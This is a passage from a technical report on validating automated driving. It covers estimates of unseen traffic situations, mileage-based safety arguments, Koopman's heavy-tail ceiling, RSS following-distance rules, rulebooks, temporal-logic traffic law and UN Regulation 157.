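where $n$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once. If a fleet logs 100,000 encounters and 400 kinds occur exactly once, about 0.4 per cent of future encounters, or one in 250, will be of a kind that isn't in the log.

This works because the next encounter on the road is in almost the same position as the last record in a shuffled log. That record is new to the rest of the log exactly when its kind occurs only once in the whole log. This is true of 400 of the 100,000 records, so the chance is 0.4 per cent. *Forking* (2026), a paper about overfitting in trained models, gives the exact version, in which the expected unseen share after $n$ observations equals the expected number of kinds seen once in $n + 1$ observations, divided by $n + 1$. The paper also applies a version of the estimate to text, to predict how often a short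 sequence of words would continue in a way that the training data did not contain. The predictions were between 86 and 94 per cent of the measured share, which is somewhat low but close enough to be useful.

An unseen situation is not necessarily one that the car gets wrong. Pal and colleagues split a system's accuracy into its accuracy on well-supported kinds and on the rest, each weighted by how often they occur. Suppose that a car handles 99.9 per cent of familiar encounters correctly, and 90 per cent of unfamiliar ones because its broad rules happen to fit. With 0.4 per cent unfamiliar, the residual is

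$$0.996 \times 0.001 + 0.004 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0014$$

or 0.14 per cent. About 70 per cent of these errors happen in familiar situations, like the crash in Tempe, so in this case improving the existing rules would help more than looking for new situations.

The Good–Turing method can also predict how many new kinds further driving will reveal. *UCS* (2026), a paper on choosing examples for language models, uses the formula

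$$t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - t^4 f_4 + \dots$$

where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice, and so on, and $t$ is the amount of new data divided by the amount already collected. Suppose the log has 400 kinds seen once, 150 seen twice, 80 seen three times and 50 seen four times. For another 50,000 encounters, $t$ is 0.5, and the formula gives about 170 new kinds. The forecast becomes unreliable when the new data greatly outnumber the old. At $t = 10$, the formula multiplies $f_{10}$ by ten billion, so a small accident in the log can change the answer enormously. A company can forecast next month's surprises from its log much better than those of a fleet ten times the size.

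### When to stop collecting

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, tried to determine when engineers could stop gathering new types of traffic situation. They treated this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to calculate how many football stickers a child has to buy to complete an album. The child fills most of the album quickly, but finding the rarest stickers takes much longer.

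The method starts with recorded driving sorted into types. The engineers then add a hypothetical unseen type, choose a probability $p$ for it, and scale down the other probabilities so that they all still sum to 1. A computer draws situations at random until it has seen every type, and repeats this many times to estimate how many samples are needed to see them all with a chosen confidence. If the engineers already have more samples than that and no new type has turned up, they can stop.

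A short calculation gives nearly the same answer when the imaginary type is much rarer than the others. The chance of missing it in $S$ independent samples is $(1-p)^S$, which falls to 1 per cent when $S$ is about $4.6/p$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, that is 46,000 samples. Hauer and colleagues' simulation of motorway driving with 45 known types gave 46,561. Their hypothetical engineers had 50,000 samples, which was enough. If the type occurred once in 100,000 samples, the engineers would have needed 512,982 and would have had to collect more.

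The number of samples required depended mainly on how rare the rarest type was. The number of known types made little difference, since 15 types required almost as many samples as 45. The team invented three of its four sets of frequencies and admitted that these could be far from reality, so the experiment shows how the method behaves but not how much driving is needed on real roads.

The method can also miss the long tail. It can make engineers confident that they haven't missed any single type that occurs once in 10,000 samples, but they could still have missed 10,000 types that each occur once in ten million. Each is far too rare for the test to detect, yet together they make up one encounter in a thousand. The Good–Turing estimate can detect them as a group, because a log of 50,000 samples would contain about 50 of these encounters, nearly all of them the only one of their type. This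 works only if whoever sorts the log recognises them as new.

### What counts as one kind?

Automatic sorting may fail to recognise new kinds of situation. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort recorded motorway traffic into categories, then applied Hauer's method to those categories, in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. The network puts each situation into the closest existing category, so a cow on the motorway would be classed as some kind of ordinary traffic unless the engineers added a check for situations that fit no category well.

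The number of categories is also a choice, and it can affect whether the same recordings look complete. In a poster with the same title, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2026) report trying 64, 128 and 256 categories, of which the network used 64, 128 and 253. With more categories, the situations in each were more alike, and a measure of how mixed the categories were fell from 0.56 to 0.35 on test data. But individual categories also became rarer, so engineers would need more data before they could call the collection complete.

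Pal and colleagues found the same effect in data from two people wearing motion sensors. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's angle gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78, with a larger share of the data in kinds with few examples. When they divided the recordings more finely still, about 95 per cent fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They got roughly the same figure for 275 hospital admissions and took the match as evidence that the problem is general, but the evidence is weak because both figures depend on how finely they divided a small sample.

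Engineers who build rule-based programs need categories fine enough that one response is right for every situation in a category. If the log doesn't record police officers, a red light that an officer is overruling counts as an ordinary red light, however long the log is. Merging categories can lower the number of unseen kinds of situation but can't raise it, so an estimate from coarse categories is at best a lower limit.

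Driving researchers use "coverage" for several other measures. According to *What Did I Learn?* (2025), de Gelder and colleagues distinguish how much of the operational design domain a set of recordings covers from how much of the recorded driving fits a catalogue of scenarios. They describe scenarios with tags that experts choose in advance. Roßberg and colleagues object that such tags can't detect a situation for which there is no tag. ONCOCIN's rule checker had the same weakness. The literature also defines "scene", "situation" and "scenario" inconsistently, according to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026).

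Situations are harder to count because the same objects can combine in different ways. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), compares a pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. The car should stop for the fixed sign, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go, but with the construction worker it should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign.

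*WM-Cov* (2026), a paper on simulated driving tests, measures coverage by counting pairs of features as well as single ones. This is a modest standard. Twenty yes-or-no features have 760 possible pairs of values, and eight well-chosen tests can include all of them. But the features can combine in more than a million ways, so those eight tests would get a full score for pairs after trying less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of the combinations. The score also counts common and rare pairs equally, so it doesn't measure how often a company's cars will fail.

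### Miles without a death

Safety researchers can avoid arguments about kinds by counting only outcomes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If $F$ is the chance of a death in one mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $(1-F)^n$, or approximately $e^{-Fn}$. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent:

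$$e^{-Fn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{F} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

If no deaths occur in n miles of driving, we can be 95% confident that the death rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that cars cause fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

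Even 275 million miles is optimistic, because a car safer than human drivers could easily cause a death in that distance. Human drivers would cause about three. A car twice as safe would cause 1.5 on average, and its chance of causing none is only 22 per cent. A car ten times as safe would cause none about three times in four. After a single death, a car would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. For a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers, measuring that rate to within 20 per cent would require data from about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving.

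Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. The time needed depends heavily on fleet size. A fleet of 3,000 cars, driven as intensively, would cover 275 million miles in about five months. Testing for more common events also takes far fewer miles. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives about four million miles.

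The calculation has other limits that a larger fleet doesn't remove. The result applies only to roads and conditions like those in the test, while the benchmark includes motorways, country lanes and motorcycles, and the death rate per mile for motorcycles was about twenty times the average. The software must also stay much the same throughout the test. If the company changes it halfway, the earlier miles are evidence about a different program, and some of the changes may have been fixes for problems the test revealed.

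### Fixing surprises one at a time

A car may not become steadily safer as its test miles add up, even though companies fix problems as they find them. Koopman (2018), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, showed why with two imaginary cars that each have an unsafe surprise about once in a million miles.

The first car can face 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, each kind occurs about ten times. If the engineers fix every kind they see, they will probably fix all 100.

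The second car can suffer 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once in 100 billion miles. It has the same number of surprises in a billion miles, about 1,000, but nearly all are of different kinds. Fixing them removes 1 per cent of the kinds and leaves 99,000. The average distance between surprises rises from a million miles to

$$\frac{100 \text{ billion}}{99{,}000} \approx 1.01 \text{ million miles}$$

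Koopman called this the heavy-tail ceiling. Halving the second car's rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles of testing. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concluded that if the tail is long enough, test-driving cars and fixing each failure might never make them acceptably safe. The cars would also have to detect unexpected situations and cope with new ones.

The numbers are assumptions, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his slides. But a company could find out fairly early which car its own resembles. After 100 million miles, each car would have had about 100 surprises. About 37 of the first car's surprises would be the only one of their kind so far, compared with almost all of the second car's. This is the Good–Turing estimate again, applied to failures instead of encounters. If a company publishes only its total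 number of failures, it leaves out how many were the only one of their kind, which would show whether its fixes are likely to work.

The ceiling also depends on how many kinds of surprise each fix repairs. Koopman's calculation assumes one. If engineers tested variations of each surprise, as Templeton proposed, and each fix repaired ten related kinds, the fixes from the same billion miles would remove nearly 10 per cent of the second car's surprises. If each fix repaired a thousand kinds, the fixes would remove almost all of the surprises. But some fixes fail or cause new problems.

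### Weighting by harm

Levesque also considers the size of rare events. He imagines someone sampling from a trillion numbers, most of them tiny, to estimate their average, which is 100,000. After ten draws, the sample average is 100. Numbers of a million then turn up about once in a thousand draws, which raises the average to about 1,000. After a million draws, a single number of ten billion raises it to 10,000. It stays there until after a billion draws, when a number of 100 trillion raises it to 100,000.

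Levesque asks the reader to treat each number drawn as the deaths a new technology would cause in a year. The problem it addresses now kills 36,000 people a year. For the first billion draws, the technology looks much better than the present, and after that it looks much worse, although more than 99.9 per cent of the outcomes are good throughout.

Levesque's example works because each group of outliers is a thousand times rarer than the last but ten thousand times larger. Deaths in individual car crashes don't grow that way. A crash may kill one person, or several dozen if a bus is involved, but not ten thousand times as many as the worst crash before it. For single crashes, the danger in the tail comes mainly from the number of kinds of rare situation, as in Koopman's second car. Levesque's example fits better where one fault, such as a bad software update, can affect thousands of cars at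 once.

Weighting errors by harm can still reverse the ranking of two systems. The table shows the errors two imaginary cars make in a million encounters, assuming a needless stop costs one dollar in delay and driving into the path of an ambulance costs 100,000 dollars on average.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | 1,000 | 99 |
| Drives into an ambulance's path | 0 | 1 |
| Coverage | 99.9% | 99.99% |
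| Total harm | 1,000 dollars | 100,099 dollars |

Car B makes a tenth as many mistakes as Car A but does a hundred times as much harm. Car A remains better as long as the ambulance case does more harm than 901 needless stops. People may disagree about how many delayed passengers equal one injury, but few would put the figure as low as 901. The comparison would be closer if some of Car A's needless stops blocked a fire engine.

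Pal and colleagues propose a version of their unseen share that weights each kind by its harm. Someone has to supply weights for kinds that nobody has seen, and the log can't provide them because the most harmful kinds may be missing from it. Koopman compares severe crashes to a lottery's grand prize. The odds of winning the American Powerball grand prize are about one in 292 million, so a record of a million tickets would almost certainly not include a winner. Anyone who judged the lottery from that record would conclude that nobody wins large prizes. Engineers can reduce the problem by thinking about what could hurt people before it happens.

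### When another rule repays its cost

Even if a rule would help, it may not be worth writing. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed a similar choice in law. Lawmakers decide in advance what a rule requires, such as a speed limit, whereas a judge decides later what a standard requires, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Kaplow argued that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often, because the cost of writing it is spread over many uses.

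A remote assistant plays a role like the judge's, deciding what is sensible in one particular case. Suppose that writing, testing and maintaining a rule costs $w$, that the situation will arise $n$ times before the rule goes out of date, and that leaving each case to an assistant costs $c$. The rule repays its cost if

$$n \cdot c > w$$

If a rule costs 20,000 dollars and a call costs two dollars, the situation has to arise at least 10,000 times to justify the expense of the rule. XCON's rules went out of date quickly, so a new rule may not stay useful for many years.

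Suppose, in the earlier model, that a fleet has a billion encounters a year and each rule must repay its cost within one year. With a million kinds and $s = 1$, only about the first 6,900 rules do so. They cover 65 per cent of encounters and leave nearly 350 million calls a year. With $s = 2$, about 250 rules repay their cost and leave roughly 2.5 million calls. Fewer rules are therefore worth writing when the tail thins out quickly, but they cover far more encounters. If the tail thins out slowly, the service could become uneconomic long before the rule writers run out of rules to write.

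If a new rule can conflict with old ones, its cost rises with the size of the rulebook, and rule writers should stop earlier. A larger fleet justifies more rules, since every car can use the same rule. With ten times as many encounters, about 69,000 rules would repay their cost in the first case.

When there is no time to call anyone and the fallback is a crash that costs a million dollars on average, the 20,000-dollar rule is worth writing even for a situation that the whole fleet meets once in fifty years, provided that the rule lasts that long. So engineers should write rules both for common situations and for rare but dangerous ones. Levesque's engineering strategy of working down from the most common cases reaches the dangerous ones too late.

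The legal comparison is limited because a court can decide after the event what a standard required and award damages, but a car must act before the collision. For fast decisions, the alternative to a specific rule is a broader rule or a learned planner, rather than a person.

### Clusters and change

Most of these estimates assume that encounters are independent, but in traffic they often aren't. Suppose a herd of cows wanders onto a road, and a car waiting there records the scene every five seconds. In ten minutes it produces 120 records of cows. Because cows appear in more than one record, the Good–Turing estimate counts them as familiar, although the fleet has met them only once. Pal and colleagues' recordings had a milder form of this problem, because each five-second window overlapped the next by half.

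Engineers can count each incident once, but they then have to decide what a single incident includes. A power failure that turns off a hundred traffic lights could be one incident or a hundred. Counting it as one is probably better for estimating how often unfamiliar things happen, but engineers need to count it as a hundred when deciding how many remote assistants to employ that evening.

Location causes a similar problem. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal situations that occur in the mountains. Their method would still correctly show that the collection was complete for the flatlands. Koopman gives examples of local knowledge that a driver needs, including the chairs some people use to reserve parking spaces and the road closures for foot races. A car could drive for years in one city without encountering the customs of another.

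The estimates also assume that the world doesn't change. Suppose the engineers of Koopman's first car have fixed all its kinds of surprise, each of which occurred once in 100 million miles. Ten new kinds, just as rare, now appear every year, for example because people buy new vehicles and cities change their streets. If the fleet drives 100 million miles a year, each new kind takes a year on average to turn up. There will soon be about ten undiscovered kinds at any time, and the fleet will have about ten surprises a year, or one every ten million miles.

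A fleet that drives a billion miles a year would find each new kind of situation ten times as quickly. It would still have about ten surprises a year, because driving more doesn't stop new kinds from appearing, but that is only one every 100 million miles. So growth on familiar roads makes each mile safer, if every car gets the fixes. Growth into new cities is riskier, because it can add many unfamiliar kinds at once.

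## Writing traffic rules that cover many situations at once

The junction rule about "something in the car's path" covers a fallen sofa without naming it. Several research groups have tried to handle the long tail by finding a small set of broad rules like this one and showing that they work together.

### A following distance with a proof

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driving systems for car manufacturers, looked for a planning method that they could prove safe. They estimated that human driving causes about one death per million hours, and that the public would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that a car meets this standard would take about 30 billion miles of test driving. They also distrusted tests based on a list of scenarios, because engineers can tune a car to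 pass the listed ones without making it safe in others.

No planner can prevent every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with vehicles on all sides, can't escape if one of them swerves into it. The Mobileye team therefore aimed for a car that never causes a crash. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), gives mathematical form to the legal duty to take reasonable care, starting from five rules:

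1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on priority when another road user fails to give it.
4. Drive more cautiously where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that can be prevented without causing another.

For two cars in one lane, the first rule becomes a minimum distance between them:

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a)^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

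- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
- $b_{\min}$ is the least braking that the rear car then applies.
- $b_{\max}$ is the hardest braking that the front car may apply.
- The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour). The response time is 1 second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². At worst, the rear car accelerates to 22 metres a second and covers 21 metres before it brakes. It then needs 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must therefore be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

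When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car has $\rho$ seconds to respond and must then brake at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$ until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe. The proof that it never hits the front car is by induction over time. The car sets off with a safe gap and can't collide while the gap stays safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, there is still just enough room for the required response, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the car in front. The same argument applies when it next moves. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of the model with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

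With more vehicles on the road, the car works out separately how it must respond to each one and obeys the strictest requirement, so fifty vehicles need no more rules than two. This works only because the required responses never conflict, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules with that in mind. They explain that the model would fail if it required a car to speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind, because the car would have to speed up and slow down at once if the car ahead were braking. RSS thus avoids some of the conflicts predicted in argument A4, partly by leaving out rules that would cause them.

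A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and they must correct whichever distance became unsafe last. A driver who drifts towards a car alongside must therefore stop drifting.

A green light gives a car priority over traffic facing a red one, but the car must still avoid collisions when it can. For example, it must stop for a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has room to do so.

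### What the guarantee assumes

The proof holds only if the front car never brakes harder than $b_{\max}$. Suppose the front car in the example above brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 20 metres instead of 25. In the worst case, the rear car needs 81.5 metres to stop but has only 76.5, and it hits the front car at about 6 metres a second. If the rear car had held its speed during the response time, it would have stopped with 6.5 metres to spare, so the worst-case assumptions leave some margin.

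A higher $b_{\max}$ is safer but requires a longer gap. If $b_{\max}$ were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow normally. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that RSS relies on distinguishing assertive from aggressive driving, a distinction that depends on what a particular society accepts.

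If every road user followed the model and its assumptions held, there would be no collisions. Among ordinary drivers, the model guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a collision, as the model defines blame.

The proof also assumes the sensor readings are correct. If the radar measures the front car's speed as 22 metres a second instead of 20, the formula gives 51.25 metres, which is more than five metres too short. Mobileye's answer was to use at least two independent sensing systems that can each detect any object. Suppose each system misses a dangerous object in one hour out of 30,000. If the misses are independent, both systems fail in about one hour out of a billion. But heavy fog can impair two kinds of sensor at once, and then both fail together far more often than this calculation predicts.

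The crash in Tempe shows both the strength of RSS and its dependence on perception. RSS doesn't need a rule about jaywalking, because it requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who enters the road while there is room to stop, even if the pedestrian has no priority. Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away, and even with the gentle braking in the example, a car needs only 81.5 metres to stop. But RSS depends on information about how she was moving, which Uber's software lost whenever it changed her label. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a person standing still in a residential street needs a clearance of about 50 centimetres. With Uber's input, a planner that followed RSS could therefore have allowed the car to pass a metre away from someone who was walking into its path.

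The model needs further assumptions about things the car can't see at all, such as a child behind a parked van. Assuming that the fastest possible vehicle is hidden behind every fence would make the car drive far too cautiously.

### Ranking the rules

Some rules have to give way to others. An Optimus Ride car in Boston waited behind a stopped car because the company had programmed it never to cross a double yellow line. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that would have let it pass. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, which used the method on its own driverless cars.

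In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit. The rulebook also ranks the rules. An outcome $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane beside a solid line, and a lorry is approaching in the other lane. This table adapts an example from Censi and colleagues, with the most important rule on the left.

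| Path | Collides | Stays blocked | Passes too close | Crosses the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the van | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Until the van leaves |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Cross the line at once | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 seconds |
| Let the lorry pass, then cross | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 seconds |

The planner works through the rules from left to right, and at each rule it discards every path that scores worse than another remaining path. The collision rule removes the path that crosses the line immediately, the next rule removes the one that stays behind the van, and the clearance rule removes the one that squeezes past. The car lets the lorry go by and then crosses the solid line. If the line rule ranked above the clearance rule, the car would squeeze past the van instead. Censi and colleagues tried both orders, without a lorry, with the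 planner for their Renault Zoe test car. The planned path crossed the boundary under one order and stayed in the lane under the other.

The method depends heavily on what counts as "blocked". The last car in a queue at a red light also blocks the lane, and under this ranking the planner would cross the solid line to overtake the queue. The rule writer has to exclude queues from the definition, and the car then has to tell a queue from a parked van. This is much the same problem as in Brooks's examples of rubbish trucks and plumbers.

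The ranking can also settle moral questions. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues made the planner register two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too late to avoid hitting one of them. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were its own fault ranked higher, it avoided blame by staying in its lane, but hit the vehicle driving the wrong way at a higher speed. The team says this second ranking captures the idea behind RSS. They argue that national or global regulations should set such priorities after public debate.

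NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. That would be far fewer than the 772 rules XCON had in 1980. But they didn't explain their estimate, and a single rule can need a complicated scoring function, as "stays blocked" does.

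Adding rules later is also risky. A new rule provably preserves the existing order of outcomes if it ranks below all the others. But a rule about obeying police officers has to outrank the rule about traffic lights, so it can't go at the bottom. Engineers who add it near the top have to check whether it changes decisions that were already right.

### Traffic law in formal logic

Instead of inventing rules, engineers can start from the law. In 2020, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of traffic rules in a formal language. The same year, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated part of the law for German motorways, using the national regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary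 language that lawyers could check, then turned it into temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In simplified form, their rule about following distance is

$$G\big(\text{ahead in lane} \wedge \neg O_{[0,3]}(\text{starts to cut in}) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big)$$

Here $G$ means "at every moment" and $O_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the last three seconds". A car must therefore keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, except during the three seconds after that vehicle starts to cut in.

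Maierhofer and colleagues presented nine rules and checked eight of them on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. About 63 per cent of the vehicles kept a safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit, and only 37 per cent obeyed all eight rules. Every vehicle obeyed three of the rules because the recordings contained no stopping, reversing or traffic jams, so the data hardly tested those rules. The study measured how people drive and didn't test whether a car that follows these rules could handle a motorway. A car that obeyed all eight would drive differently from most of the vehicles around it, although the researchers argue that its faster reactions would let it keep up with the traffic.

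The law's vaguer phrases were the hardest to translate. The team had to choose a number for each:

| Idea in the law | Meaning in the test |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly | Slowing by more than 2 m/s², or by that much more than the vehicle ahead |
| Only slightly faster | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane, each at 10 km/h or less |
| Impeding traffic | At least 54 km/h below the speed the car could be driving |
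| Road wide enough for an emergency lane | At least 7 metres |

These numbers make the rules testable, but they can also create new exceptions. The law prohibits abrupt braking without a reason. In the formula for this rule, only other vehicles count as reasons, so a car that brakes hard for a fallen sofa on an otherwise empty motorway violates it. Adding obstacles to the formula would fix this case, but trying to list every valid reason to brake runs into McCarthy's qualification problem again.

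Two years later, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff published five rules for junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. They tested the rules on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. The recordings came from two German junctions with priority signs. They had to use a simulator for traffic lights. About 90 per cent of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, which required a three-second halt, and most of the rest rolled slowly past the line or stopped slightly beyond it.

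These rules fix two faults in the six junction rules at the start of this report. A car must stop for an amber light only if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². Stopping from 50 kilometres an hour at that rate takes about 24 metres, so a car five metres from the line may continue. If a light is not working, the car ignores it and follows the priority signs or gives way to traffic from the right, instead of waiting for the light to be repaired.

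The model still can't represent Turing's fault, in which a light shows red and green at once, because each light must be either red, yellow, green or inactive. Maierhofer and colleagues also left out police officers' signals, pedestrians, cyclists, buses and blocked views, which include much of what makes a city junction difficult. They said they limited the road users and junctions they covered for lack of space, and they planned to add pedestrians and cyclists later.

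### Language models as translators

Translating laws into formal rules by hand is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models to do it. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT-4 and an older model to turn German and Vienna Convention rules into temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) uses four stages to translate laws into rules in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from the law.

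A language model could make it practical to write the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues had in mind, and to repeat the work for every country. It can suggest a number for "slightly faster", but that doesn't settle what the phrase means. A mistranslated rule can still be a valid formula, so someone has to compare the result with the law. A lawyer can check the intermediate version in ordinary language without learning logic. Even translating each rule correctly would not be enough, because several rules can apply at once, in combinations that the translators did not check.

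Other researchers use language models while the car is driving. *SanDRA* (2025) combines a language model's driving decisions with reachability analysis, which calculates where vehicles could go next. The model can draw on what it learned in training about rubbish trucks and road works, while a general, hand-written rule rejects manoeuvres that could cause a collision. If this check is sound, a bad suggestion from the model should delay the car but not cause a fatal crash.

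### A motorway lane narrowed by law

Governments can also reduce the number of situations an automated car will face before engineers write any rules. UN Regulation 157 sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads while the person at the wheel does something else. It came into force in January 2021, and the treaty record of the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties. The regulation covers only roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. This legally defined operational design domain has some of the physical separation of a railway.

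The first version of the regulation covered speeds up to 60 kilometres an hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, so it applied mostly to traffic jams. In 2020, Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 kilometres an hour, and later amendments did so.

The regulation includes its own general rule, a minimum following distance that depends on speed. According to the text on Lexploria, a legal database, the minimum gap at 60 kilometres an hour is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. Other formulas give quite different distances when both cars travel at that speed.

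| Source of the rule | Assumptions | Minimum gap at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues | 0.3 s response, braking of 10 m/s² behind and 10.5 in front | 5.7 m |
| UN Regulation 157 | 1.6 s time gap | 26.7 m |
| RSS | The values in the 56.5-metre example | 43.9 m |

For dangers that its specific rules don't cover, the regulation requires a system to do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". To make this testable in emergencies, such as another car cutting in, it includes a simple model of a driver who notices the danger, takes about a second to react and then brakes fully. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the system should too. But a careful person who sees a car drifting towards the lane often slows down early, while the model driver does nothing until the danger is clear. In this respect, the model sets a lower standard than "competent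 and careful" suggests.

The best-known system approved under the regulation was Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot. Carscoops reported that it worked at up to 95 kilometres an hour in Germany but only up to 60 in the United States, which has its own approval rules. In January 2026, electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* reported that the company was pausing such systems. According to WardsAuto, American buyers of the new S-Class would get a system that the driver has to supervise, while Mercedes worked on a successor for speeds up to 130 kilometres (81 miles) an hour. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

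This is weak evidence about whether rules can cover a motorway lane. It does illustrate a drawback of a narrow domain, since every condition that excludes difficult situations also excludes journeys on which a customer could use the system.

### Where the difficulty goes

One objection to general rules is that they move the long tail into perception, vague words and the choice of numbers instead of removing it. The objection is stronger for some of these than for others.

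General rules are worthwhile for perception because a car following a distance rule needs to know where an object is and how it moves, but usually not what it is. Improving those measurements makes the car safer around cows, sofas and vehicles that don't exist yet, whereas a rule about cows helps only with cows. The car still needs some classification, because it should brake for a child but not for a plastic bag or a cloud of steam. Uber added its one-second delay because its software raised so many false alarms.

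The objection is weaker for numbers. The gaps at 60 kilometres an hour differ by a factor of nearly eight, so the choice matters, but there are only a few numbers to choose. Engineers can measure brakes and road grip, and governments already trade safety against speed when they set speed limits. A poor value also affects every journey, so it is easier to notice than a missing rule for a rare event.

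Vague words are the hardest part of writing general traffic rules. Whether a lane is blocked, or a driver had a reason to brake, depends on what people are doing and why. Each definition needs exceptions, and there may be as many exceptions as there were situations in the original list.

General rules only partly handle the case of the officer at the junction. Suppose the light is green and an officer is holding traffic back for an ambulance. A car that follows RSS but doesn't recognise officers may still drive forward, but it must brake if the ambulance enters the junction while there is room to stop. This removes much of the danger without any rule about officers or ambulances. If the light is red and the officer waves the car through, the distance rules don't help, and the car stays at the line, which is perfectly safe under the model.

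## Hand-written planners compared with learned ones, 2023 to 2026

A learned planner does not need a written definition of a blocked lane or of a good reason to brake. It trains on recordings of human drivers and may pick up their judgement of such things. Researchers can test whether it does by running hand-written and learned planners in a simulator with the same streets and traffic. Since 2023, many have used nuPlan, which draws on about 1,300 hours of driving recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore.

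### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, the simulator replays what a human driver did, and at each moment the planner proposes a path without controlling the car. Its score depends on how closely these paths match the human's. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planner's path, so each decision affects the situations that follow.

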